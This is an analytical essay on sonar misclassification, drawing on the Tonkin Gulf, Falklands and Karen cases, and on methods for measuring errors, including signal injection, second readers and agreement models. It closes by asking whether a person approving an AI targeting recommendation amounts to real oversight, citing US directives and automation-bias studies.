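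Both ships began evasive turns at high speed. Their rudders reflected the noise of their own propellers, and the Maddox's sonarmen reported this as more torpedoes. The ship turned to avoid them, which created more noise. Commander Herbert Ogier's *USS Maddox Report of Tonkin Gulf Action of 4 August 1964* (1964), published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, records at least 26 sonar contacts that the crew judged to be torpedoes. The sonarmen had trained mostly at 15 to 20 knots and did not know how the ship sounded at 30. Ogier wrote that it had not seemed appropriate to question their reports during the action.

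Three weeks later, Ogier still considered the first three contacts valid. By his count, 23 of the 26 classifications (88%) were wrong, while Hanyok counted all 26 as wrong.

The Turner Joy's sonar detected no torpedoes all night. Ogier gave this little weight because that type of sonar had missed torpedoes known to have passed close by in exercises. This was reasonable, since hearing nothing is weak evidence if the sonar often misses torpedoes. The submarine crew in 2015 mistakenly treated the absence of trawl noise as strong evidence. Both crews needed to know how often their equipment would detect the source of a sound when it was present.

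Four men on the Turner Joy also reported seeing a torpedo wake, and Ogier cited this in support of the first sonar reports. But the sighting came just after the ship had turned to avoid a torpedo the Maddox had reported. The sighting, the sonar reports and the radar interpretation were therefore not independent, though they seemed to support one another.

Less than two hours after the shooting stopped, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, sent a message in which he blamed many of the reports on "freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonarmen" and asked for a complete evaluation before any further action. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) also quotes his next message, sent 81 minutes later, in which he was certain that the original ambush was real but still suspected that propeller noise explained some of the torpedo reports.

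US aircraft bombed North Vietnam later that day, and on 7 August Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in the region. Hanyok found that officials in Washington relied mostly on intercepted messages that intelligence analysts had mistranslated or wrongly combined. The sonar errors played a smaller part. A classified journal printed his study in 2001, and the agency released it in 2005, 41 years after the event. The published accounts do not mention an automatic sonar classifier.

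### Krill, whales and a flooding tube

During the 1982 Falklands war, the Argentine submarine San Luis fired at a contact that was probably a swarm of krill. *¿Listas para el combate?* (Sciaroni, 2014) describes the attack. On the night of 8 May, the crew were trying to classify a contact when they heard a noise astern that they thought might be a torpedo. Commander Fernando Azcueta ordered decoys and evasive manoeuvres. Soon afterwards, the first contact seemed to be approaching at a range of 2,500 yards. Azcueta judged that it might be a submarine and fired a torpedo at it.

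The torpedo exploded 16 minutes later on the contact's bearing. The crew might have taken this for a hit, but Sciaroni thinks the torpedo probably struck the seabed. Even at its slower setting of 17 knots, it would have covered 2,500 yards in under five minutes. Later analysis suggested that the contact was krill, and none of the British submarines in the region had been nearby. The krill identification is less certain than that of the Karen, because nobody recovered anything from the contact.

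Three days later, the San Luis fired at a British frigate and was preparing a second shot when the crew heard another possible torpedo. They abandoned the shot, then realised that the noise came from water flooding one of their own torpedo tubes. They could correct this mistake quickly because they knew what their own submarine was doing.

The British made many more attacks on doubtful contacts. Sciaroni and Smith (2020), in *Go Find Him and Bring Me Back His Hat*, count at least 31 torpedoes, 49 depth charges and 21 mortar salvoes fired at sonar contacts after the British put the Argentine submarine Santa Fe out of action on 25 April. The San Luis, then the only Argentine submarine in the war zone, survived and was back in port by 19 May, so any later attack could not have been on an Argentine submarine. Baird Maritime's *BOOK REVIEW* of their history suggests that many of the victims were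 whales.

These figures do not give an error rate because they count weapons, and a crew may fire several at one contact. War on the Rocks describes many of the contacts as false or ambiguous, but some of the weapons may have landed near the San Luis. The British knew from intercepted messages that it was in the area. On 1 May, after it fired its first torpedo, they hunted it for a day with dozens of depth charges and several torpedoes.

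An attack on a whale does not prove that the crew classified it as a submarine. They may have thought the contact was unlikely to be a submarine but attacked anyway, because a missed submarine could sink a ship, while attacking a whale wasted only weapons. A crew that weighed these risks correctly could attack dozens of false contacts for each real one. That would be a poor policy in the Irish Sea in peacetime, where a false contact might be a trawler, or on a ship running out of torpedoes. To judge whether the British crews classified badly, a historian would need to know how likely they thought each contact was to be a submarine before they fired.

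### An aid to recognise torpedoes

The US Navy later tried to automate the kind of judgement that went wrong on the Maddox. Its Torpedo Warning System for aircraft carriers used a towed array of hydrophones to detect, locate and classify approaching torpedoes. Software combined the sonar data with radar tracks and sent alerts to consoles on the bridge and in the carrier's combat centre, according to *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System* (2017) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. A companion system, the Countermeasure Anti-Torpedo, was supposed to destroy the incoming weapon.

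The Navy installed versions of the system on carriers before it had finished testing them. In one series of tests on the USS Theodore Roosevelt, the Navy completed only two of its four planned events and the contractor only one of five, partly because of bad weather, according to DOT&E's 2015 report on the system. In October 2017, problems with the test equipment, the stand-in torpedoes and the interceptor disrupted the plan again. The Navy completed three events in those tests and the contractor completed six, according to DOT&E's 2018 report.

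In that report, DOT&E found that the warning system had shown "some capability to detect incoming torpedoes". But it also found that the significance and effect of false alerts were unknown, according to The War Zone's *The Navy Is Ripping Out Underperforming Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes From Its Supercarriers*. The Navy suspended development in September 2018. According to Defense Daily, the Navy's acquisition chief later confirmed that it was cancelling the whole defence system because of poor performance, after spending more than $700 million on it.

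Nine tests were too few to measure even the hit rate well. If the system had detected the torpedoes in all nine, its true hit rate could plausibly have been as low as 72% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The false alert rate depends on how the system behaves during ordinary sailing, so more torpedo tests would not have established it. To be 95% confident that the system averaged fewer than one false alert a month, the Navy would have needed about three months of operation with none.

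A system that raised one false alert a week would produce about 26 in a six-month deployment, probably with no real torpedo among them, because torpedo attacks on carriers are so rare. The crew might learn to ignore the alerts, or might keep making emergency turns. The findings concern the equipment and are not evidence that a carrier crew ever showed automation bias. The problem extends beyond this one failed programme, as DOT&E lists fewer false alerts among the Navy's aims for the AN/SQQ-89A(V)15, a sonar system for surface ships that also warns of torpedoes.

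### Would an aid have done better?

On the afternoon of the Karen collision, the submarine's crew misclassified most of the fishing vessels around them. Labelling every contact a fishing vessel would have been correct for 61 of the 68 fishing and merchant vessels, or 90%. Even an aid that made many errors could therefore have classified the vessels more accurately than the crew did. The crew was overloaded that afternoon, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would have performed in quieter water.

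A machine-learning classifier might not have helped. One trained only on the DeepShip dataset would have had no label for fishing boats. Unless it rejected the Karen as unfamiliar, it would have given the trawler one of its four merchant-ship labels and seemed to confirm the crew's mistake. An aid that recognised fishing boats mainly by their trawl noise could have failed for the same reason as the crew. A count of the fishing vessels seen on AIS the day before, which requires no machine learning, might have been more useful.

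On the Maddox, too, a fairly simple aid might have been enough, such as a display that showed each torpedo report beside the ship's own turns. The officers could then have seen that the reports followed the turns. The San Luis's crew made a similar connection for themselves when they traced the supposed torpedo to their own tube. An aid that only detected torpedo-like sounds might have classified the noise as a torpedo 26 times, as the Maddox's sonarmen did.

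The crews' expectations were not always at fault. The British were right to expect a submarine near the Falklands, and the Maddox's crew had good reason to expect torpedo boats. The submarine crew in the Irish Sea would have done better to rely more on what anyone could have expected to find there. An aid can tell a crew what to expect in an area, but if its label is based on that same expectation, the crew should not count the label as fresh evidence.

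### Errors that nobody notices

The public record does not show how often crews misclassify contacts, because it consists mostly of errors that caused visible damage and cases that someone reopened years later. If the Karen's nets had been a few hundred yards away, the submarine would have passed without incident and its crew would have gone on believing they had met a merchant ship. The investigators concluded from the vessels' positions that the submarine must have come within 4,000 yards of several other fishing vessels before and after the collision, and those close passes became public only because of the collision.

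The opposite error is even less likely to come to light. If a crew mistakes a merchant ship for a trawler and keeps its distance, the submarine arrives late and nobody investigates. Suppose crews make both errors equally often, but an accident report follows one in 1,000 cases of mistaking a trawler for a merchant ship and only one in 100,000 cases of the reverse. Mistaking a trawler for a merchant ship would then appear 100 times as common in the public record. Correct classifications leave almost no public record, so we can't calculate an error rate per contact.

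Historians often need the enemy's records to confirm a wartime error. Hanyok needed North Vietnamese messages to establish where the torpedo boats had been, and the krill explanation is credible partly because historians know where the British submarines were. A crew that fires at a false contact in peacetime, or follows a real submarine that it has labelled a merchant ship, may never learn that it was wrong.

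Accidents are also too rare to show whether an aid is working. The collisions with the Antares and the Karen were more than 24 years apart. If a new aid halved or doubled the number of trawlers that crews misclassified, the change might not show up in the accident record for decades.

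## How can errors be found when the truth is rarely learned?

Sonar operators can learn from a mistake only if somebody later establishes what the contact was, and on most watches nobody does. Mackie (1967), in *Human Factor Problems in Anti-Submarine Warfare*, described feedback on performance as "almost totally lacking" during routine operations. This is partly because targets are rare. Days or weeks can pass without one, as Arrabito, Abel and Lam (2007) note in *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*. Contacts also fade before the crew can get closer, and a submarine trying to stay hidden can't use active sonar to check.

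Even operators who frequently analyse contacts may not improve. In the 1974 summary, Mackie pointed out that many contacts are never positively identified, so an operator who assumes that a wrong classification was right will keep using the same faulty reasoning. Mackie's team recommended testing every submarine sonarman, supervisor and instructor on classification at least once a year, and basing promotion partly on the results. As far as Mackie knew at the time, the Navy had done neither.

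### Attention over a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Psychologists began studying it during the Second World War, when radar operators on British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch. N. H. Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with a clock whose pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then fell more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

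In many later experiments, both hits and false alarms fell. This suggests that observers can often still tell signals from background as well as before but become less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from background, seems to fall mainly when signals are hard to make out, events come quickly, or observers have to compare what they see with something they remember. Sonar operators often have to find a faint signal and compare it with a remembered signature, so they may lose sensitivity too.

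The rarity of signals also affects detection, apart from time on watch. In *Effect of Signal Incidence on Detectability*, a study for the US Navy, the company Tracor showed observers photographs of a sonar display. The probability of detection fell linearly as signals became rarer, though it did not approach zero.

The decline does not always occur. In *Aural Detection Performance Over a 129 Minute Simulated Sonar Watch*, Russotti and Greeb (1973) had 18 experienced submarine sonar operators search by ear for contacts hidden in ship noise. After 43, 86 and 129 minutes, they measured how loud a particular contact had to be for the operator to detect it half the time. The results did not change significantly during the watch or differ significantly from those of a test the day before.

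But these operators heard six contacts in every 43 minutes, and the experimenter confirmed or rejected each report. Both conditions are unusual at sea, where watches are also much longer, typically 8 to 12 hours on ships and submarines according to Arrabito and colleagues. The experiment suggests that two hours of listening need not tire operators if there are contacts to find and they learn whether their reports are correct.

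### A record with no misses

Suppose a crew meets 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are targets. The aid flags 100 contacts, including 16 of the targets, and the crew investigates only those 100.

| | Targets | Other contacts | Does the crew learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 84 | Yes |
| Not flagged | 4 | 896 | No |

The aid flagged 16 of the 20 targets, a hit rate of 80%. But the crew knows of only those 16, so its records give a hit rate of 100%. Statisticians call this verification bias, which occurs when the result of a test determines whether anyone checks the truth.

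The false alarm rate calculated from the records is also wrong. It is 100%, because the aid flagged every harmless contact that the crew has identified, but the true rate is 84/980, or 8.6%. Only the positive predictive value is correct, at 16%, the share of flagged contacts that were targets.

This could mislead engineers comparing two versions of an aid. Suppose an update finds only 10 of the 20 targets and raises 30 false alerts. The recorded hit rate stays at 100%, and the positive predictive value rises from 16% to 25%. Every figure the engineers can calculate correctly has improved or stayed the same, even though the aid now misses half the targets.

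Operators leave contacts out of the record even without an aid. Mackie wrote in 1967 that operators usually do not report echoes they reject at a first quick judgement, which leaves nothing to check later. Wylie and Mackie described a peacetime habit of reporting "no contacts", which keeps valid contacts out of the record along with false ones.

### Agreement between operator and aid

If the truth is missing, agreement between the operator and the aid is a poor substitute for it. An operator who copies every label will agree with the aid 100% of the time, whether the aid is right about 95% of contacts or 55%.

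Partial copying is harder to spot because the same agreement rate can occur with or without it. Suppose the operator and the aid agree on about 90% of contacts when choosing between "submarine" and "not submarine". They might each be right 95% of the time and make unrelated errors. Or they might each be right only 70% of the time, with the operator copying the aid on three contacts out of four and judging the rest independently.

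Operators can also copy an answer without meaning to. In Mackie's experiment, a suggestion changed the clues that sonarmen reported hearing. Agreement between the operator and the aid is therefore informative only if the operator records a classification before seeing the aid's. The software should store both answers and any later change, because the final answer alone can't show whether the aid influenced the operator.

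### Putting known targets into the data

Signal injection means inserting known artificial targets into live or recorded sonar data. The software records what it inserted and when, so it can count misses, which ordinary records leave out.

Marine biologists and survey companies have the same problem when they listen for whales. CSA Ocean Sciences' *PAMGuard Quality Assurance Module for Marine Mammal Detection using Passive Acoustic Monitoring* (2020) notes that there was then no way to establish how many animals a listening system missed. The project produced an injection tool for PAMGuard, an open-source program for detecting marine mammals. According to PAMGuard's *SIDE Overview*, the tool picks a random time and a range, depth and bearing for an imaginary animal. It creates a series of calls, makes them as faint as they would be at that range, and adds them to each hydrophone's signal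 with the right delay so that the software can also work out their direction. It then checks whether any detection overlaps the calls in time and frequency.

PAMGuard can run many of these tests in quick succession to see how well its detectors work in the current noise. It can also run random drills, inserting calls every few hours for days or weeks, which tests the operator's alertness as well.

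For sonar, injection seems to improve performance as well as measure it. Mackie, Dennis Wylie and Malcolm Smith ran the main experiments and reported them in 1994 in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*. In the first four, watchkeepers looked for passive sonar targets on a visual display. They detected targets markedly faster when they were given injected targets and feedback on their performance, and the advantage generally grew as the watch went on. They also spent significantly more time looking at the search display.

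Participants became more willing to report targets and more efficient at detecting them, with a modest rise in false alarms. They quickly recognised most of these false alarms and reported them as such. The fifth experiment provides unusually direct evidence for this subject because it used trained sonar operators and prototype displays of an advanced sonar, though the task was to detect targets rather than classify them.

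### Why does it help?

Injection makes targets more common and gives operators feedback, and either could explain the improvement. Mackie, Wylie and Smith found that the higher target rate did not fully explain it. A recent experiment with students suggests that the number of targets is the more likely explanation.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one experiment with 81 students, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a target to 150 ordinary ones, and 80% of the added displays contained the same letter. Students found that letter in 78.9% of the ordinary displays where it appeared, up from 70.5% in a session without the added displays. The improvement did not depend significantly on whether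 students got feedback on the added displays. The researchers concluded that the added targets worked mainly by making students expect that letter more often.

Students with feedback did better overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but these averages include the session without extra displays, so the two groups may have differed in ability. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tested feedback by itself on 119 students who watched for certain pairs of digits for half an hour. Students who were told their response time and whether they were right were faster than those with no feedback, but no more accurate. Accuracy rose during the session even without feedback, so there was no decline for feedback to prevent.

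The students in both experiments had something new to look at every few seconds. Feedback may matter more on a long sonar watch, where an operator can miss a target and not know it for hours. A navy that wants the benefit would do best to provide both, as Becker and colleagues recommend.

### Inserted threats at airports

Airports have used a similar method on a much larger scale. Threat image projection adds X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the scans of roughly 1% to 4% of the bags that security officers screen. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was artificial. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat. European rules require extra training for officers whose hit rate is too low.

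Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many threats an officer must see before the hit rate reflects ability more than luck. Reliability, the share of the variation between officers' scores that comes from real differences between them, reached 0.7 after about 100 threats, provided the threats were hard enough for officers to miss more than 10% on average.

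Reliability rose with the number of threats as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If an airport's test scores have a reliability of 0.7 with 100 threats, it would need about 171 threats to reach 0.8 and about 386 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues cite advice to require at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. A sonar operator who got one injected target every two hours on an eight-hour daily watch would take 25 days to reach 100 targets and more than three months to reach 386. The numbers needed for sonar could differ because they depend on how much operators vary in ability.

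The airport could also check whether officers' scores on artificial threats reflected how well they detected real ones. Its staff had recruited people to try to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and these scores predicted the results of nearly 1,200 of the attempts. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another, so the link may not be equally strong everywhere. Navies could run a similar check by comparing operators' scores on injected targets with their performance against a friendly submarine.

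The results are useful only if someone collects them. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that some airports had not sent their results to the national database, which limited how far the Transportation Security Administration could use them to improve training.

### How many injected targets are enough?

Suppose a navy wants to be 95% confident that a crew and its aid miss fewer than 5% of a certain kind of target. If the true miss rate were 5%, the probability of finding all of n injected targets would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So finding all of 59 injected targets is enough, if the tests are independent and the injected targets are as hard to find as real ones.

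The test has to be longer if the navy is willing to accept some misses:

| Miss rate to rule out | No misses allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 targets | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The navy must choose the number of allowed misses beforehand. If it planned 59 targets and added more after each miss until the crew passed, the result would no longer give 95% confidence.

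The shortest test also fails many good crews. A crew that misses only 2% of targets has about a 30% chance of finding all 59. With 124 targets and up to two misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 55%.

At one injected target every four hours, presenting 59 targets takes about ten days of continuous watches. But results from 59 loud targets in quiet water are weak evidence about performance on faint ones in a storm. Testing five types of target at three noise levels, with 59 targets for each combination, would take 885 targets, or nearly five months at the same rate. Engineers can test the aid alone much faster by running the same signals through it using recordings, but testing the operator requires watches in real time.

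Each update to the aid also needs new tests, because the old version's misses may be poor evidence about the new one. Testing every update with a crew at sea would be impossible if people can retrain the model in minutes, as they can with the SensorMAX system tested in 2026. It would be more practical to run a fixed set of recorded targets through every update automatically, and use live injection to find out how operators respond.

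### Testing the operator and the aid together

An overall hit rate can hide how an operator uses the aid. Suppose software injects 100 targets, with these invented results:

| | Injected targets | Reported by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The aid flags the target | 80 | 76 |
| The aid stays silent | 20 | 4 |

The operator finds 80 targets, the same number the aid flags on its own. The operator has rejected four correct alerts and found four of the 20 targets the aid missed. If the same operator finds 12 of 20 equally difficult targets with the aid switched off, the operator probably missed about eight targets by relying on the aid when it gave no alert. Counting accepted alerts would not reveal these misses.

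To measure how often the operator accepts false alerts, the software must inject known harmless contacts as well as targets. These could be recordings of trawlers that the aid is likely to call submarines. Similarly, when airports project threats onto real bags, the system records only hits and misses. Buser and colleagues note that some systems also insert images of whole bags known to be harmless, which lets them measure false alarms.

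### Where injected targets mislead

Engineers can inject only the targets they have recorded or can imagine. This affects both what the test measures and what operators learn to find. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, all the extra displays contained the same letter, and students improved at finding that letter but not the other. The other letter did not become significantly harder to find, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra targets did harm. But a sonar crew that practised only on old diesel submarines might do very well on its tests without getting better at noticing a new type.

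Artificial targets may also be recognisable. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 security officers rate 600 images with inserted threats. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

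The average hit rate at that airport was 88%. If officers had found all the unrealistic threats, their hit rate on the realistic ones would have been about 82%. The flaws could not have raised the average by much more than that difference, and they probably raised it by less, since officers probably missed some of the unrealistic threats too. But officers who learn to look for the flaws could keep a high score while becoming worse at finding real weapons.

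PAMGuard's designers made their artificial calls recognisable so that operators would notice them without mistaking them for real animals, which could interrupt a survey. This works for testing alertness, but it makes the calls a poor test of classification, and according to PAMGuard, classifiers for particular species will reject them or label them at random. A navy would need more realistic targets and a reliable way to tell the crew that a contact is artificial before anyone changes course or prepares a weapon.

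Injecting artificial targets also changes what operators expect. If 1,000 contacts include one real target and the software adds 30 artificial ones, 30 of the 31 targets will be tests. Operators may become more willing to report targets, which is part of the purpose, but they may also assume that any convincing target is a drill. This does little harm if they report it anyway and immediately learn whether it was artificial, but it could be dangerous if they get into the habit of waiting for the software to identify drills.

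### Exercises, spot checks and later intelligence

Exercises with friendly submarines provide real sounds in real water, and the submarine's log later shows where it was. The exercises can also test whether crews and aids do as well on real targets as on injected ones. But the exercises are infrequent, the submarines are familiar types, and the crews know that a submarine is nearby.

That knowledge can change performance considerably. In Wylie and Mackie's experiment with the Navy commander, 74% of the men's "good" reports on one type of pulse were correct, compared with 94% when they thought the task mattered. Wylie and Mackie also believed crews on routine peacetime duty reported less readily than either of their test sessions suggested. Exercise results therefore probably show what a crew can do at its best.

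The most direct way to correct verification bias is to investigate a random sample of unflagged contacts. In the earlier example, the aid left 900 contacts unflagged, including four targets. If the crew investigated 90 of these at random, it would have about a 66% chance of finding no target at all. If it found none, it still could not rule out as many as 27 missed targets (at 95% confidence), which would put the aid's hit rate at only 37%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, the crew would need to investigate more than half of the 900.

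Sampling therefore requires many checks when targets are rare. A crew could reduce the number by checking a larger share of the contacts that came close to the aid's threshold and giving each missed target found among them less weight in the calculation. It would still need to check some contacts that the aid rated as clearly harmless, because a new type of submarine might be among them.

Intelligence that later identifies a contact requires no extra work from the crew, but it can arrive months or years after the watch. It is useful only if the ship has kept the recording, the aid's original label and version, and the operator's answer. Ships that broadcast their positions are easy to identify afterwards, while a foreign submarine may never be identified, and analysts are more likely to investigate contacts that someone already considered important. An aid's accuracy on contacts identified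 this way may therefore be much higher than on the rest.

### A second reader

A second reader, who examines the same data without seeing the aid's flags or the first operator's answers, can help estimate how many targets were missed. Suppose the crew investigates every contact that either the aid or the second reader marks. It confirms 16 targets marked by the aid and 15 marked by the reader, with 12 marked by both. The aid flagged 12 of the reader's 15 targets, so its estimated hit rate is 80%. If the aid's 16 targets are 80% of the total, the estimated total is 20, including one target that both missed.

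The estimate is rough because there are so few targets. Finding 12 of 15 is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

The calculation also assumes that the aid is as likely to find a target the reader misses as one the reader finds. Faint targets, however, are hard for both. If the aid still found 16 of the 20 targets and the reader still found 15, but they had 14 in common, the aid's estimated hit rate would be 14/15, or 93%, when its true rate was 80%. Collecting more targets would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

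A second reader is also expensive, and Becker and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether one reduces misses of rare targets. A navy could have someone ashore review a random selection of recorded hours. This would show whether the aid and the operator were missing contacts that a fresh listener could hear, though it would not help the crew at the time.

### Estimating accuracy without the truth

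Statistical models can estimate accuracy even when nobody has identified any contacts. They infer each contact's true identity from the pattern of agreement among several judges.

Take an aid, an operator and a second reader who each label contacts "submarine" or "not submarine". Assume that each is equally accurate on both kinds of contact, is right more than half the time, and makes errors unrelated to the others'. Let x be the share of contacts on which the aid and the operator agree, y the share for the aid and the reader, and z the share for the operator and the reader. The aid's accuracy, a, then follows from:

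2a − 1 = √((2x − 1)(2y − 1) / (2z − 1))

This works because two judges with unrelated errors agree more often when both are more accurate, and the agreement rates of the three pairs are enough to calculate all three accuracies. If the agreement rates are 62%, 65% and 60%, the right-hand side is √(0.24 × 0.30 / 0.20), or 0.6, so the aid is right 80% of the time. The same method gives 70% for the operator and 75% for the reader.

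Now suppose the operator copies the aid on half of the contacts, chosen at random, and judges the others as before. The aid and the operator now agree on 81% of contacts, and the operator and the reader on 62.5%. The formula gives:

| | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | 80% | 93% |
| Operator | 75% | 86% |
| Second reader | 75% | 67% |

Copying makes the aid and the operator look much better than they are. The reader, who copied nobody, looks the worst of the three. A navy that trusted these figures might stop using the reader, the one person whose disagreement could expose the aid's mistakes.

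The agreement rates don't reveal this, because three accuracies can be found that fit them exactly. More elaborate models allow accuracy to differ between targets and non-targets, or include more judges to test for dependence, but they still need some assumption about how the errors are related. In sonar, faint targets can lead judges to make the same errors even if no judge copies another.

The assumption is more reasonable if the judges use different evidence, such as sonar and radar. A navy can also use injected targets to measure how often the aid, the operator and the reader all miss the same target, and include that rate in the model. The result would then depend on whether the three share errors as often on real targets, which a navy could check during an exercise, at least for familiar submarines.

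## Is human approval of an engagement recommendation real oversight?

A navy can require a person to approve every attack its aid recommends, even if it is unsure how often the aid is wrong. This protects a trawler that the aid has mistaken for a submarine only if the person can recognise the mistake and has the time and authority to refuse. Current US policy requires the navy to test the aid and train its operators, but sets no standard for how many of the aid's mistakes an operator must catch.

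### What the rules ask of the person

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

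The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the directive does not require manual control of a weapon, only human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons.

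An aid that recommends an attack and waits for approval would normally count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Such systems do not need the senior review that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons, so a system can avoid the review because a person approves each target, even if that person approves every one. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it might not cover a separate sonar classifier, though a captain may fire a torpedo because of the classifier's label. According to Just Security, it is similarly unclear how the definitions apply to AI that proposes courses of action to commanders.

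The directive's testing requirements are mostly about the machine. Hardware and software must undergo realistic tests, and later changes must be tested too. Operators must have training and an interface they can readily understand. Operational tests normally use military personnel, so they may reveal that operators approve too many wrong recommendations. But the directive sets no limit on the share of wrong recommendations that operators may approve, or of correct ones they may refuse.

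A draft defence bill would create some useful records. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. Systems would have to keep the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. But sonar crews could report only the failures they knew about, so a wrong attack on an unidentified contact might never be reported.

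Joint Service Publication 936, the British policy on dependable AI, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The wider British policy calls for meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context. Neither requirement includes a test for the operator, so an official applying them to a sonar aid would need a separate standard for what the operator must be able to detect.

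International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed only to hold more talks, aiming to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, and left open whether those rules would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement creates no duty yet to test machines or operators, and any eventual rules may not cover a weapon that fires only after a person approves.

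### Why approval can work

An operator can catch an aid's mistakes by using evidence the aid does not have. Suppose the aid classifies a contact from a few seconds of sound, while the operator has followed it for an hour and noticed that it keeps stopping and turning over a fishing ground. Even an operator who is less accurate than the aid on average may recognise this contact as a trawler. As the earlier formulas show, two moderately good judges can do considerably better together than either alone if their errors are unrelated.

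The operator may also know things that no recording contains, such as a ceasefire, a ferry route or an allied submarine's plans. Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, similarly argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that ground combat requires people to infer intentions and weigh context in ways that AI cannot. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, including the open ocean. That would not include the Irish Sea, where the submarine that struck the Karen had dozens of fishing vessels around it.

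A person who must answer for an attack also has a reason to examine the evidence carefully. In 2009, Ramos authorised fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan, wounding two fellow Rangers, and immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Accountability worked as intended after the event, but it did not prevent the mistake. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all seemed to point to the enemy. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports.

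The best argument for requiring approval is that no weapon is launched until someone gives it. If the operator is unsure, or the radio link to headquarters fails, the weapon stays in its tube. A submarine crew with time to spare can use the delay to collect new evidence, for instance by changing course to get a better estimate of range, so approval can add more than a second opinion on the same data.

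### Why approval can fail

People sometimes follow wrong advice even when evidence against it is in front of them. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice from an aid made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, regardless of their experience.

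Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where people do not look at the available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where they know about that evidence but follow the aid anyway. Making operators open the right display might correct weak bias, but it would not help an operator who has seen the contrary evidence and decided to trust the aid instead. Some students in Manzey's spacecraft experiment fit neither category neatly, because they looked at the readings but misremembered them.

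Sometimes the operator has no real chance to check the system's recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues mention reports that Israeli analysts using an AI system called Lavender during the Gaza war sometimes spent only a few seconds on each proposed target. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable time to verify the targets, the resulting errors were wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. On that view, the fault lies mainly with whoever set the pace, and training the analysts to be more sceptical would have done little good.

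Approval can also fail when the operator has time but no separate evidence. A sonar operator who replays the same five seconds of sound may hear what the aid's label suggests, as Mackie's listeners did. If the attack turns out to be a mistake, the operator's approval will be on record, and the navy may blame the operator for an error that nobody in that position could have found.

### Patriot and Aegis

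The US Army and Navy have used similar air-defence systems for decades, but with different ideas about the operator's role. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Each can leave identification to the crew, identify threats and prompt the crew to engage them, or fire automatically unless someone stops it.

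Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. A later review criticised the Army for training operators with rote drills that gave them little practice in using judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misclassified two allied aircraft and shot them down, killing three aircrew. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was set to require human approval, and a person approved the engagement of a misidentified track.

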